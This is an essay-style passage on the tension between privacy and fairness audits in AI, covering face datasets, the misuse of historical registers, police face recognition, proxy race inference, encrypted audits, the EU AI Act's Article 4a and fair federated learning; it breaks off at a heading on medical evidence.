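IBM's Diversity in Faces dataset used photographs in a way that few of the people in them could have foreseen. In January 2019 IBM offered researchers annotations for about a million Flickr photographs, including measurements of each face and estimates of age, sex and skin colour. It hoped that a more varied set of faces would make face recognition fairer. The photographers had published the pictures under licences that allowed reuse, but NBC News reported in March 2019 that IBM had not told them or the people they photographed about the project.

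An Illinois law requires companies to get written consent before they collect a scan of someone's face geometry, and sets damages of $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. Two Illinois residents, Steven Vance and Tim Janecyk, each sued IBM in January 2020. That July they sued Amazon, Google and Microsoft for obtaining the dataset. In 2022 a federal judge ruled in favour of Amazon and Microsoft because too little of what they had done with the dataset took place in Illinois. So a person may have a legal right over their face data but be unable to enforce it against a company that downloads the data in another state.

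People in the IBM case mainly lost control over their data, and it is hard to say how much that harmed them. The most serious evidence of harm from stored data comes from population records. Governments have repeatedly used ordinary administrative records against minorities, which is an example of function creep, the use of data for a purpose other than the original one. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) collects such cases. Dutch officials kept an unusually complete population register that included religion. In the Second World War, the German occupiers used it, along with a special registration of Jews, to find people for deportation. About 73% of the Jews in the Netherlands died, compared with 40% in Belgium and 25% in France. The countries differed in other ways too, but the quality of the Dutch records probably contributed to the higher death rate.

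In 1942, the US Census Bureau gave the army neighbourhood counts of Japanese Americans, which helped the army round them up. Those counts contained no names, which shows that removing names from data does not protect a group that someone wants to find. In 1943, after a wartime law had loosened its duty of confidentiality, the bureau also handed over names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in Washington, D.C. In Rwanda in 1994, militias at roadblocks picked out Tutsi by the ethnicity on their identity cards. Belgian colonial rulers had begun recording ethnicity on the cards six decades earlier.

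A set of unlabelled faces is much less dangerous than a register of names, religions and addresses. But it can become more dangerous after people have agreed to be in it, because a fairness audit needs group labels and face recognition can attach names to faces.

A record can also frighten people without revealing much. Before Zimbabwe's 2018 election, the electoral commission collected voters' photographs, fingerprints and addresses. Opposition parties had wanted such a system because they hoped it would expose fictitious voters, but poll workers did not check the fingerprints. Global Voices' *How Zimbabwe's biometric ID scheme (and China’s AI aspirations) threw a wrench* (2020) reports that ruling-party agents went door to door the day after the election, writing down the serial numbers on voters' registration slips, and that one community group said the party wanted to find out how people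 had voted. The Engine Room's *Digital ID in Zimbabwe* also reports that party members had persuaded some people that the system could reveal their votes.

### What happens when a government turns the improved system on the group

In the same year, Zimbabwe's government signed an agreement with CloudWalk, a Chinese company, for a face-recognition system that the police and security services would use. It would cover street cameras, airports, stations, banking and a national database of faces. According to Foreign Policy's *Beijing’s Big Brother Tech Needs African Faces*, the deal required the government to send CloudWalk data on millions of Black faces so that the company could train its software to recognise darker skin. The US Treasury also describes this requirement, and adds that CloudWalk developed software to track Tibetans and Uyghurs. Kuda Hove, of the Media Institute of Southern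 Africa, told Foreign Policy that people had not consented to this use of their data and that no law or regulator gave them a way to object.

There is much less evidence that the faces ever reached China than there is for the terms of the deal. In May 2018 CloudWalk was training on pictures it had collected itself while it waited for the government's database, according to Biometric Update's *Implementation of CloudWalk facial recognition technology in Zimbabwe progressing in stages*. Shortly before the July election, Foreign Policy reported that the agreement was on hold and described the transfer as still to come. Travers's *Algorithmic Coloniality* nevertheless cites the Foreign Policy article among the reports that confirm the transfer, but also mentions an account that the deal stalled when Zimbabwe asked for a discount. Zheng's *Capturing the Face* identifies the key source as a since-deleted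 interview with a CloudWalk research director in the Chinese newspaper Global Times.

The cameras did arrive, and Travers's Zimbabwean informants said that the targets included opposition politicians, civil society leaders and people who express political views on social media. Zheng reports from the same research that the government had not put the cameras in high-crime areas and that they had not led to any convictions. Other Chinese companies, including Huawei and Hikvision, also supplied cameras, so one cannot trace a particular harm to CloudWalk's software or to any improvement in it. A company spokesman told Foreign Policy that any violation of privacy would depend on how the government used the system, and compared CloudWalk to a country that sells weapons abroad.

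Zimbabwe's 2021 data protection law does not explicitly address the risks of AI, according to Msonza (2025) in *State of Internet Freedom in Africa 2025*. Harare has since arranged for more face-recognition cameras from a different supplier.

Consent and secure storage would not have solved the main problem here. Even if every Zimbabwean in the training data had volunteered and CloudWalk had guarded the pictures perfectly, a government that watches its opponents would still have gained a better tool for doing so, and it could have used that tool on people who had not volunteered.

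### Hassein's argument against inclusion

Hassein (2017), in *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition*, argues that because of this kind of harm, Black people should not want face recognition to include them at all. He sympathised with Buolamwini when he heard her describe wearing a white mask so that face software would detect her, but he thinks the technology's use by police and other state agencies matters most. Half of American adults were already in a police face-recognition database, and Baltimore police had used the technology to identify people who took part in the unrest after Freddie Gray's death.

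Hassein does not believe that police will ever use facial recognition to benefit Black people or to hold officers to account. If he is right, software that reliably recognises Black faces mainly helps the state watch Black people, who may gain "some temporary advantages" when it fails to recognise them. He would rather activists demand a ban on police use, or develop ways to fool the cameras, than help improve the software.

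Much of this depends on which errors the software makes. A missed match can hide someone from the police, but a false match can lead them to an innocent person. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of British police software, the software produced far more false matches for Black people than for white people at the looser setting. It missed only slightly more matches for Black people at the strictest setting, so being harder to recognise did very little to hide them from the police.

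This seriously weakens the idea that bad recognition protects anyone, but it doesn't weaken the case for a ban, because a ban would prevent false matches as well as correct ones. Andrus and Villeneuve take a position close to Hassein's. They argue that when deploying a system is the greater source of harm, collecting demographic data to correct its bias will probably do more harm than good, because it draws attention to a problem that looks solvable and away from whether the system should exist.

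### The harm of being misread or left out

Police have arrested people because of false face-recognition matches, and some faced charges as serious as murder (University at Buffalo, 2024). In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for stealing watches, after software matched a blurry picture from the shop's camera to his old driving licence photograph. They held him for about 30 hours. In 2023 they arrested Porcha Woodruff, a Black woman who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking, after software matched her to a police photograph from 2015. Detroit settled with Williams in 2024 and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest people based on a face-recognition match alone.

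*Arrested by AI*, a Washington Post investigation from January 2025, counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after face-recognition matches. The true number is unknown because many police departments don't disclose when they use the software. Police could have cleared most of the eight through basic steps such as checking alibis. More training data might have prevented some of these matches, but a rule like Detroit's also reduces the danger, without requiring anyone to be recorded. In both Detroit cases, the match depended on a photograph that the state had kept for another reason, so Williams and Woodruff were harmed by being recorded as well as by being misidentified.

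Outside policing, being left out of the data can be worse than being included, because a health service can hardly direct help to a group whose illness it does not measure. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked for the race of everyone treated for symptoms of COVID-19, but state and local agencies often left it out. Andrus and Villeneuve report that this largely obscured how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino communities were to the virus until the data improved.

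*Data Feminism* (D'Ignazio and Klein, 2020) uses the term "paradox of exposure" for this double bind, in which the people who stand to gain most from being counted can also be in the most danger from it. A survey that records how many trans people live in a city could persuade officials to pay for a clinic, but a later, more hostile government could use the same answers to find them. The benefit depends on whether anyone acts on the count, while the danger depends on who can get hold of the answers, so people can be put in danger even if the clinic is never built.

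Sometimes people suffer both harms at once. During China's strict pandemic controls, many African residents of Guangzhou, especially those who had overstayed their visas, could not get the health code needed to move around the city. They were locked out of homes and shops while the authorities watched them more closely. Zheng describes them as invisible to the apps but "hyper-visible to the state". Guangzhou is also where CloudWalk had developed its software for recognising African faces.

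### Police use as accuracy improves

Face recognition has become accurate enough for British police to scan crowds routinely. London's Metropolitan Police reported that its live cameras scanned more than 3 million faces in the year to September 2025 and led to 962 arrests. The force counted ten false alerts, eight of which involved Black people. Ten false alerts are too few to establish a difference between groups, but they are also very few for so many scans. The British government announced in January 2026 that it would increase the number of vans with these cameras from ten to fifty.

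This growth came just after the results on racial differences in the older custody-photograph software became public in December 2025. The replacement software may reduce those differences, but it does not change whose photographs the police keep. They still hold pictures of many people who have never been convicted, although the High Court ruled their retention policy unlawful in 2012. Groups that police detain more often remain overrepresented among those pictures.

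As error rates fall, the harm of being misread becomes rarer and Hassein's worry matters more. More pictures of Black faces in the training data might have prevented some of London's eight false alerts, but would not address a Black Londoner's objection to the police scanning everyone who walks past.

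## Must a developer know who belongs to the group, and may it by law?

A developer that needs no more photographs or recordings may still need to know which group each person belongs to, because it can't carry out a fairness audit without that information. For some people, the group label is more dangerous than the photograph or recording itself. Developers have therefore tried to guess the labels instead of asking for them, or to use people's answers without letting anyone see them.

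### Why an audit needs group labels

Suppose a model makes 50 mistakes on 1,000 people, 100 of whom belong to a minority. If five of the mistakes are on the minority, its error rate is 5%, the same as everyone else's. If all 50 are, its error rate is 50% and everyone else's is zero. The overall error rate is 5% either way, so an auditor without group labels can't tell the two cases apart. Dong and Wang make the more general point in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) that such problems are largely intractable without demographic information or assumptions.

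An audit can use a random sample of the group instead of a label for every user, but people who volunteer a label are not a random sample. At LinkedIn, about 6% of US members have stated their race or ethnicity in a voluntary survey. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to correct statistically for who had answered. The corrected results showed the direction of a bias correctly but did not reliably show its size.

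### What practitioners say about getting labels

*What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 38 people from 26 organisations, mostly technology companies, about their attempts to obtain demographic data. Almost all described access to the data as a significant barrier. Nearly every company that collected its own data had people's age and gender. Few interviewees could use data on race unless they worked in hiring, healthcare or, occasionally, finance, so most did not try to test for racial bias.

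Privacy law was one reason not to collect demographic data, though few interviewees thought it ruled out collection entirely. Company lawyers preferred to avoid the risk. They also worried that a company that found discrimination but had no plan to fix it would be easier to sue. Managers feared bad publicity, and users were suspicious. When a social media company asked its users for more demographic information so it could diversify search results, they wanted to know what it would stop showing them.

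US law forbids lenders from discriminating in mortgages and other kinds of credit. It requires them to collect demographic data on mortgage applicants, but nearly bars them from collecting it on applicants for other credit. One interviewee in finance said that regulators do not enforce the rule against discrimination by sexual orientation because they know the data are hard to get. If so, nobody can check whether lenders follow that rule.

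An auditor may have a label without knowing what it means. One platform recorded gender as "unknown" both for users who had refused to answer and for users who had never filled in the box.

### Guessing race from surname and address

When US lenders lack data on race, their compliance teams often use proxy inference, which means guessing a person's group from other facts. The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It draws on two sets of census figures: what share of the people with a given surname belong to each racial group, and what share of each racial group lives in a given postal area. For a person with surname $s$ in area $g$, the probability of belonging to group $r$ is

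$$\Pr(r \mid s, g) = \frac{\Pr(r \mid s)\,\Pr(g \mid r)}{\sum_{r'} \Pr(r' \mid s)\,\Pr(g \mid r')}.$$

Here is an example with invented numbers and only two groups. Half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white. A certain postal area is home to 0.03% of the country's Black population and 0.01% of its white population. Multiplying gives 0.5 × 0.0003 = 0.00015 for Black and 0.5 × 0.0001 = 0.00005 for white. Dividing 0.00015 by the sum of the two, 0.0002, gives a 75% chance that someone with that surname in that area is Black. The formula assumes that within a racial group, surname and address are unrelated, which Osoba and colleagues think is probably false.

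An auditor does not have to turn this probability into a label. Instead, each person can count partly towards every group. If $p_{ij}$ is the probability that person $i$ belongs to group $j$, and $w_i$ is 1 when the model is wrong about that person and 0 otherwise, the estimated error rate for the group is

$$e_j = \frac{\sum_i p_{ij}\, w_i}{\sum_i p_{ij}}.$$

Suppose four people have probabilities of being Black of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model is wrong about the first and third. The estimated error rate for Black people is (0.9 + 0.3) / 2.0, or 60%. For white people it is (0.1 + 0.7) / 2.0, or 40%.

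Osoba and colleagues warn that vague guesses shrink the measured gap towards zero, and the shrinkage can be large. Suppose a model's true error rate is 10% for Black people and 5% for white people. Half of those tested are 80% likely to be Black, and the other half are 20% likely. Even if those probabilities are exactly right, the model errs on 9% of the people in the likely-Black half and 6% of the rest. Weighting by the probabilities gives an error rate of 8.4% for Black people (0.8 × 9% + 0.2 × 6%) and 6.6% for white people. The audit therefore reports a gap of 1.8 percentage points when the real one is 5. The method can also exaggerate a gap if a model does badly in certain neighbourhoods for reasons unrelated to race, because the audit attributes some of those errors to race.

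Proxy inference needs only names and addresses, which a company usually has. But a company can also use the guesses to target individuals with advertisements. Some practitioners whom Andrus and colleagues interviewed regarded inference as no better than collection. One lawyer pointed out that privacy laws may oblige a company to show users what it has guessed about them, and this discourages companies from guessing.

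The method also works only for traits that correlate with surnames and addresses. Disability and sexual orientation mostly don't, so an auditor has to ask people about them. BISG depends on detailed US census tables, and Osoba and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily build an equivalent for the EU, where the relevant ethnic categories differ from country to country.

### Is it acceptable to guess someone's gender?

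Dong and Wang separate two complaints about software that guesses gender. One is that the guesses are invalid, meaning they produce bad measurements. The other is that they are illegitimate, meaning they restrict people's ability to determine their own gender. By this second standard, every guess is illegitimate to some degree, because even a correct one treats gender as something outsiders can read from a face or a name.

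They also apply this to imputation, their term for guesses that an auditor uses only to describe groups or to prompt structural change. But they argue that imputation is sometimes justified because it can still produce valid measurements. In an audit of how recruiters treat job applications, for example, a recruiter who discriminates against women reacts to the name on the application. A woman called Alex may escape the discrimination because the recruiter takes her for a man. The auditor therefore needs to know how recruiters perceive each name, which it can learn by surveying recruiters.

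The argument is strongest when, as here, the discrimination depends on a guess. One of Andrus and colleagues' interviewees raised the same issue about race. A company needs data on perceived race to find out whether users treat people they perceive as Black worse, but nobody could think of a comfortable way to collect it.

Imputation is poor at detecting discrimination against trans and nonbinary people because it usually assumes that everyone is a man or a woman and that appearances reveal which. Dong and Wang distinguish this discrimination from sexism against women and object to researchers who treat the harm to trans people as a side issue. They would allow imputation only when an audit brings a benefit that no other reasonable method could, and they want auditors to guess something narrow, such as "gender as perceived from a CV", instead of gender in general.

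They also warn against dismissing all imputed data as invalid. In 2013 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG to detect racial disparities in car loans. Companies and politicians who wanted to weaken the bureau attacked the method's statistics, so a blanket rejection of imputation would have helped them.

### Calculating with answers that nobody can see

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing one another the data. He, Jahangirirad and colleagues (2026), in *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data*, describe a version for auditing hiring software. Once a hiring round is over, applicants can give their ethnicity, or another sensitive attribute, to a trusted third party that is independent of the employer. The third party codes each answer as a number $x$, picks a random number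 $r$, and makes two shares:

$$c_1 = x + r, \qquad c_2 = x - r.$$

It keeps one share and sends the other to the employer. Neither share means much by itself, but their average is $x$.

For example, let $x$ be 1 for members of a minority and 0 for everyone else. Three applicants have the values 1, 0 and 1, and the random numbers are 17, −5 and 8. The third party keeps 18, −5 and 9, which add up to 22. The employer gets −16, 5 and −7, which add up to −18. The two totals add up to 4, and half of that is 2, so the parties learn that two applicants belong to the minority, but the employer doesn't learn which two. To compare hiring rates, they also have to combine the shares with the employer's decisions, which takes more elaborate encrypted calculations based on the same principle.

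Multi-party computation gives an exact answer, whereas techniques that protect people by adding random noise make results from small samples unreliable. Employers have used it through the Boston Women's Workforce Council to measure pay gaps by sex and race without revealing their private data.

In the version that He and colleagues describe, though, the trusted third party makes the shares, so it handles the raw answers at least briefly, and applicants have to rely on it to destroy them. If the third party later colluded with the employer, the two could recover every answer by averaging the shares. The method also can't protect someone who is the only member of their group in the data, because the group's hiring rate then reveals whether that person was hired. An auditor therefore has to refuse to report on very small groups, even though the model's errors on these groups are often the least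 understood.

### LinkedIn's audit system

LinkedIn combines proxy inference with encrypted calculation. An audit team has the data on race, and a product team has the results of the model under test. Osoba and colleagues describe the following steps.

1. The audit team makes a table of members and their probabilities of belonging to each of six racial and ethnic groups. Most of these come from BISG, and some come from the voluntary survey. The team randomly changes about 5% of the survey answers and slightly blurs the most confident guesses, so that nobody can pick out who answered the survey.
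2. It encrypts the member numbers and the probabilities, sends them to the product team, and deletes its original table.
3. The product team encrypts the member numbers a second time, shuffles the rows and returns the table.
4. The product team also encrypts a table of member numbers and model results and sends it over. The audit team encrypts those member numbers a second time. The order of the two encryptions makes no difference, so anyone who is in both tables now has the same scrambled number in each. The audit team uses these numbers to match the rows and then deletes them.
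5. The audit team decrypts the race probabilities, which no longer have any member's number attached. It uses them to weight the model's results, which are still encrypted. The encryption allows it to add the results up, and to multiply them by known numbers, without reading them.
6. The product team decrypts only the combined figures for each group.

The random changes in step 1 are a form of differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can change what is released. With six groups and $\varepsilon$ set to 4.5, the team keeps a true answer with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(e^{\varepsilon}+5)$, or about 94.7%. Osoba and colleagues admit that this protection is rather weak by itself, and they rely on the encryption and deletion for most of the privacy.

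An audit of a system that ranks members compared Black, Hispanic and Native American members with everyone else and found no significant sign of unfair ranking in the top six places. A second audit, of a system that recommends items to members, found no significant differences in quality between the six groups.

The encrypted arithmetic seems reliable, since it was never off by more than 0.0003 on artificial data with known answers. But the clean audits are weaker evidence than they look, because vague guesses about race can hide a real gap. LinkedIn also treats a disparity as significant only if the groups' confidence intervals don't overlap, and intervals can overlap even when a direct test would find a difference. In the audit of recommendations, every group's score was below 80% of the score for all users in the test data, which suggests that the audited members were unlike the system's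 users as a whole. LinkedIn had to leave out everyone outside the United States and residents of certain states with stricter privacy laws.

Both teams work for LinkedIn, so although the system can protect members from a curious employee or a thief, it offers less protection if the company itself changes the rules. Airbnb and Meta involve outside organisations in their audits for racial disparities. Testing LinkedIn's software took at least ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary single-team system would have, which may put smaller companies off.

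### Will people share their data for an audit?

An audit that asks for people's ethnicity or disability works only if enough of them answer. He and colleagues surveyed 833 job seekers in European countries covered by EU privacy law and analysed 795 of the responses. They explained how hiring software can discriminate and how multi-party computation works, and participants had to pass a short test on this before continuing. Five times, participants chose between two audit designs or rejected both. They also rated each design from −3 to +3 and ranked seven design features by importance. The table converts the ratings to a scale from 0 (least acceptable) to 100 (most acceptable), with 50 as neutral. The scores are averages, not percentages of people who would agree.

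| Feature | Option | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Anonymised and encrypted | 76.2 |
| | Anonymised, encrypted and split between parties | 86.5 |
| Who stores the data | Research centre | 76.9 |
| | Non-profit organisation | 72.8 |
| | Specialised company | 56.7 |
| Who runs the audit | Auditing agency or regulator | 73.6 |
| | Company that develops hiring software | 63.5 |
| What it collects | Demographic data | 66.7 |
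| | Demographic data and hiring decisions | 70.2 |
| | Demographic data, hiring decisions and qualifications | 75.3 |
| What the data are for | Testing the software | 72.0 |
| | Testing and developing it | 78.5 |
| Payment | None | 40.3 |
| | $1 gift card | 58.9 |
| | $5 gift card | 79.9 |

Splitting the data made sharing more acceptable to participants. Surprisingly, they also preferred to give more data and to allow wider use of them. He and colleagues suggest that participants thought the extra data would do more for fairness. Payment came last when participants ranked the features directly, but it influenced their choices between complete designs the most. Sharing without payment scored below neutral, which is a bad sign for audits that depend on unpaid volunteers.

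Non-white participants were more willing to accept weak protection. They gave simple anonymisation and encryption a score of 80.2, compared with 73.6 from white participants, and they were also more accepting of companies storing the data. He and colleagues think people from disadvantaged groups put fairness ahead of privacy. Their willingness would make a representative audit easier, but it could also let a careless auditor protect them less.

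Nobody in the study gave sensitive data for a real audit. The participants were recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, so they may be more comfortable than most with exchanging information for money. They had also just read why the audit mattered, an explanation few people see when a form asks for their ethnicity.

### What privacy law forbids

Unless an exception applies, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from processing certain sensitive data, including ethnicity, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation. Information about a disability usually counts as health data. Age and gender are not on the list, which helps explain why Andrus and colleagues' interviewees could usually get that information but not data on race.

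A person's explicit consent can lift the prohibition, but only if they give it freely, and someone who wants a job may not feel free to refuse an employer. A law can also lift the prohibition for reasons of substantial public interest.

In the United States, some of the obstacles come from rules meant to prevent discrimination. Congress restricted lenders' collection of demographic data so that prejudiced lenders would not have it. Dong and Wang note that government bodies such as the tax agency and the patent office are often not allowed to collect data on race and sex either.

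For about fifty years, US agencies have practised data minimisation, which means collecting and sharing as little personal data as possible. The Privacy Act of 1974 limits what they can share with one another, and the Paperwork Reduction Act makes it slow to ask the public new questions. In 2021 President Biden ordered agencies to assess whether their programmes were fair to different racial groups. *The Privacy-Bias Tradeoff* (2023), by King and colleagues at Stanford University, found that data minimisation hampered those assessments, because agencies often had no data on race and could not easily get it from an agency that did. However, the limits on sharing also make it harder to repeat the Census Bureau's wartime disclosures about Japanese Americans.

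### What Article 4a permits

The EU has loosened its prohibition on using sensitive data to allow for bias audits. Its AI Act of 2024 distinguishes providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, from deployers, who use them. It classes some systems as high-risk, including software that helps decide who gets a job, a university place, a loan or state benefits. The original Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, replaced that rule with a new Article 4a, which extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models.

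They may use sensitive data only exceptionally, and only as far as is strictly necessary. For everyone whom the new rule adds, the suspected bias must also be likely to affect people's health or safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The amended Act, which the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out in full, adds six conditions:

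- Other data, including synthetic (artificial) or anonymised data, could not do the job effectively.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data and applies up-to-date security, including replacing names with codes.
- It controls and documents access, and only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality have it.
- It does not transfer the data to other parties or let them have access.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
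- It records why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not do.

The Act separately bans systems that infer a person's race or sexual orientation from their face or body. The ban exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired datasets, so it does not stop an auditor from sorting photographs by apparent race.

The deletion duty is a sensible protection against function creep, because a company can't lose or misuse a list it no longer has. But bias can return when a developer updates a model or different people start using it, and an auditor who has deleted the labels must then collect them again. LinkedIn's method avoids asking people repeatedly by estimating probabilities of group membership for each audit and deleting them afterwards, but it relies on guesses. Article 4a does not mention proxy inference, so it leaves open whether a developer must try it before using people's own answers.

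The ban on access by other parties also fits poorly with the preferences He and colleagues found. Their participants preferred an independent auditor to a company that develops the software, and a research centre to a company that stores data. Article 4a seems to require that the data stay inside the organisation whose system is under suspicion. Whether it allows that organisation to leave encrypted shares with a third party may depend on whether regulators treat a share as personal data.

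Article 4a permits bias checks on systems outside the high-risk class but does not require them. Providers of high-risk systems must look for bias, but the same regulation postponed that duty until well after the permission to use sensitive data took effect. The duty will apply from December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as recruitment software, and from August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

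### The case for the provision and the objections to it

EU lawmakers argue that finding and correcting bias is a substantial public interest because it protects people from discrimination. They consider the original permission too narrow because harmful bias can arise from how a deployer uses a system, or in systems outside the high-risk class. They give the example of software that scores applications for public permits or licences, which could shut some groups out of public services. They also want providers of high-risk systems to be able to prepare before their duties begin.

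The European Disability Forum (EDF), which represents disabled people's organisations, agrees that developers must correct bias but thinks this is the wrong way to do it. In *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal*, EDF objects that organisations can use information about someone's disability without asking for consent, and that companies and public bodies will mostly decide for themselves whether they need the data and whether they have kept to the limits. For instance, an employer could decide that its software might be biased and use that as a reason to process its workers' health data.

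EDF is especially concerned about unpaid use of data that are valuable because they are rare. Developers need recordings of people's faces and movements for sign-language software, and recordings of atypical speech for speech recognition. Disabled people could supply the data and bear the risks while companies own and profit from the product. Cooper and Abrams make a similar complaint about who bears the burden of active fairness.

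Other organisations share some of these concerns. EDF reports that Equinet and ENNHRI, the European networks of equality bodies and national human rights institutions that wrote the *Equinet-ENNHRI Statement on the Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposals* (2026), warned that the approach could make large-scale collection of sensitive data normal. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* makes a similar objection. More than 80 children's rights and mental health organisations and experts asked lawmakers to exclude children's data, but Article 4a contains no such exclusion.

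Europe's data protection authorities were more favourable. In January 2026 the EDPB, which brings together the national authorities, and the EDPS, which supervises the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion on the original proposal. They supported the wider permission but wanted strict limits on it, according to Abreu Advogados' *opinion on the proposed digital omnibus on ai regulation*. Mondaq reports that they would have allowed such processing only where it was strictly necessary and the risk from bias was serious. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* records that Parliament later introduced the strict necessity test in a package of amendments passed by 569 votes to 45. The final text therefore matches much of the authorities' advice.

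EDF has a strong point about enforcement. Under the original Act, equality bodies could ask a company directly for documents about a high-risk system. They now must go through the authority that checks product safety, which usually knows much less about discrimination. That authority must respond without undue delay, but if it has too few staff, the equality body may struggle to find out whether a company needed the data it used.

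The provision may also produce fewer audits than its supporters hope. Andrus and colleagues' interviewees described other obstacles besides privacy law, and Article 4a does not address the fear of lawsuits or bad publicity. A company can still choose not to check how its model treats disabled people, unless the model is high-risk and the duty to check has taken effect.

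## Can federated learning and differential privacy protect the people recorded?

Premise 4 of the dilemma is that no available method supplies the data for a correction without harming the group. Secure multi-party computation weakens this premise for audits, because it lets a developer measure errors without seeing anyone's group label. For training, the best-known techniques are federated learning and differential privacy. In federated learning, data stay on people's devices or in institutions such as hospitals, and only changes to the model leave. Differential privacy adds noise during training or to published results. LinkedIn used it when it randomly changed some survey answers.

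### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the standard form of federated learning, called federated averaging. Suppose a company wants phones to suggest the next word as people type. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. A server picks some of the available phones at random and sends them the current model, which is a long list of numbers called parameters.
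2. Each phone trains the model further on what its owner has typed.
3. Each phone sends back its new parameters and keeps the text.
4. The server averages the parameters, weighting each phone by its number of training examples.

If phone $k$ has $n_k$ examples and the selected phones have $n$ altogether, the new parameters are

$$w_{\text{new}} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k.$$

The company therefore doesn't need a central archive of everyone's messages. But the change a phone makes to the model, called its update, comes from the owner's data and can reveal some of it. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a simple model that represents a text by the words that occur in it. The update changes only the parameters for those words, so anyone who sees it can tell exactly which words the owner typed. If one is the name of an HIV drug, the update reveals a sensitive attribute. Combined updates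 from large neural networks are harder to decode, though attacks are still possible.

### Secure aggregation

A server that needs only the average of the phones' updates doesn't need to see any single one. Secure aggregation hides the individual updates, and *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) is an early proposal for using it in federated learning. Usually, each pair of phones agrees on a random number, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own, so the numbers cancel out when the updates are summed.

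For example, phones A, B and C have updates of 4, 7 and 1. A and B share the number 50, A and C share 20, and B and C share 30. A sends 4 + 50 + 20 = 74, B sends 7 − 50 + 30 = −13, and C sends 1 − 20 − 30 = −49. The server can't recover any phone's update from these numbers, but they add up to 12, which is the true total. (A real system also needs a way to cancel the random numbers when a phone loses its connection partway through.)

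With secure aggregation, the server still receives the total of the phones' updates. If all the phones in a round belong to one small community, that total describes the community. The finished model can also retain details of individual training examples, which secure aggregation does not prevent.

### Why 2% of the examples gets 2% of the weight

Federated averaging tries to minimise

$$F(w) = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, F_k(w),$$

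where $F_k(w)$ is the model's average error on phone $k$. This is the same quantity that ordinary training minimises on a central dataset, so leaving the data on phones does not by itself help a scarce group. If a group's phones hold 2% of the examples, the group gets 2% of the weight. Suppose a change to the model would lower everyone else's error by 1 percentage point and raise the group's error by 40 points. The average error changes by 0.98 × (−1) + 0.02 × 40 = −0.18 points, so training favours the change.

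The group may also be underrepresented in training. Phones typically take part only when they are charging and on unmetered wi-fi, which probably excludes some poorer users.

### Objectives that give badly served people more weight

Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, replace the fixed weights with the worst possible ones:

$$\min_w \; \max_{\lambda} \; \sum_k \lambda_k F_k(w).$$

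Here $k$ can stand for a whole group of clients (participating devices or institutions), and the weights $\lambda_k$ are non-negative and add up to 1. The worst-case weighting puts all the weight on the group with the highest error, so the method trains the model to reduce that group's error, much as group distributionally robust optimisation does.

Mohri and colleagues tested this on the same census records that Chen and colleagues used to predict income. People with doctorates, who are not a disadvantaged group in general, supplied only 413 of the 32,561 records. Accuracy for them rose from 69.6% to 71.5%, while overall accuracy fell from 82.1% to 80.1%. If everyone's errors matter equally, the change made the model worse, because accuracy rose about two points for roughly 1% of the people and fell about two points for the rest. In a test on pictures of clothes, however, accuracy improved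 both on average and for the category the model had classified least accurately.

Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, proposed a more flexible objective, called q-fair federated learning:

$$\min_w \; \sum_k \frac{p_k}{q+1}\, F_k(w)^{\,q+1}.$$

Here $p_k$ is client $k$'s ordinary weight, usually $n_k/n$. Training multiplies each client's influence by $F_k^{\,q}$, so clients with higher errors count for more. Setting $q = 0$ gives ordinary federated learning. Suppose a group has 2% of the examples and three times everyone else's error. Its share of the influence rises to about 6% with $q = 1$ and about 83% with $q = 5$. The extra influence shrinks as the group's error falls. A very large $q$ makes the method equivalent to the agnostic one.

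The table gives accuracy in per cent for ordinary training and for the value of $q$ that Li and colleagues chose for each dataset.

| Dataset | Average, ordinary | Average, q-fair | Worst 10% of devices, ordinary | Worst 10% of devices, q-fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 80.8 | 79.0 | 18.8 | 31.1 |
| Vehicle sensors | 87.3 | 87.7 | 43.0 | 69.9 |
| Tweets | 65.1 | 66.5 | 15.9 | 23.0 |
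| Shakespeare | 51.1 | 52.1 | 39.7 | 42.1 |

Q-fair learning reduced the variance in accuracy between devices by 45% on average, with little change in average accuracy. On the census records, it was also slightly more accurate than the agnostic method for people with doctorates (74.1% against 73.0%).

These results concern devices rather than protected groups, so the server can help badly served users without knowing anyone's race or disability. It needs only two totals from the selected devices, so secure aggregation could in principle hide what each device contributed. But a device can have a high error for reasons unrelated to its owner's group, and without group labels nobody can tell whether the gap between groups has narrowed.

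### Evidence from medicine

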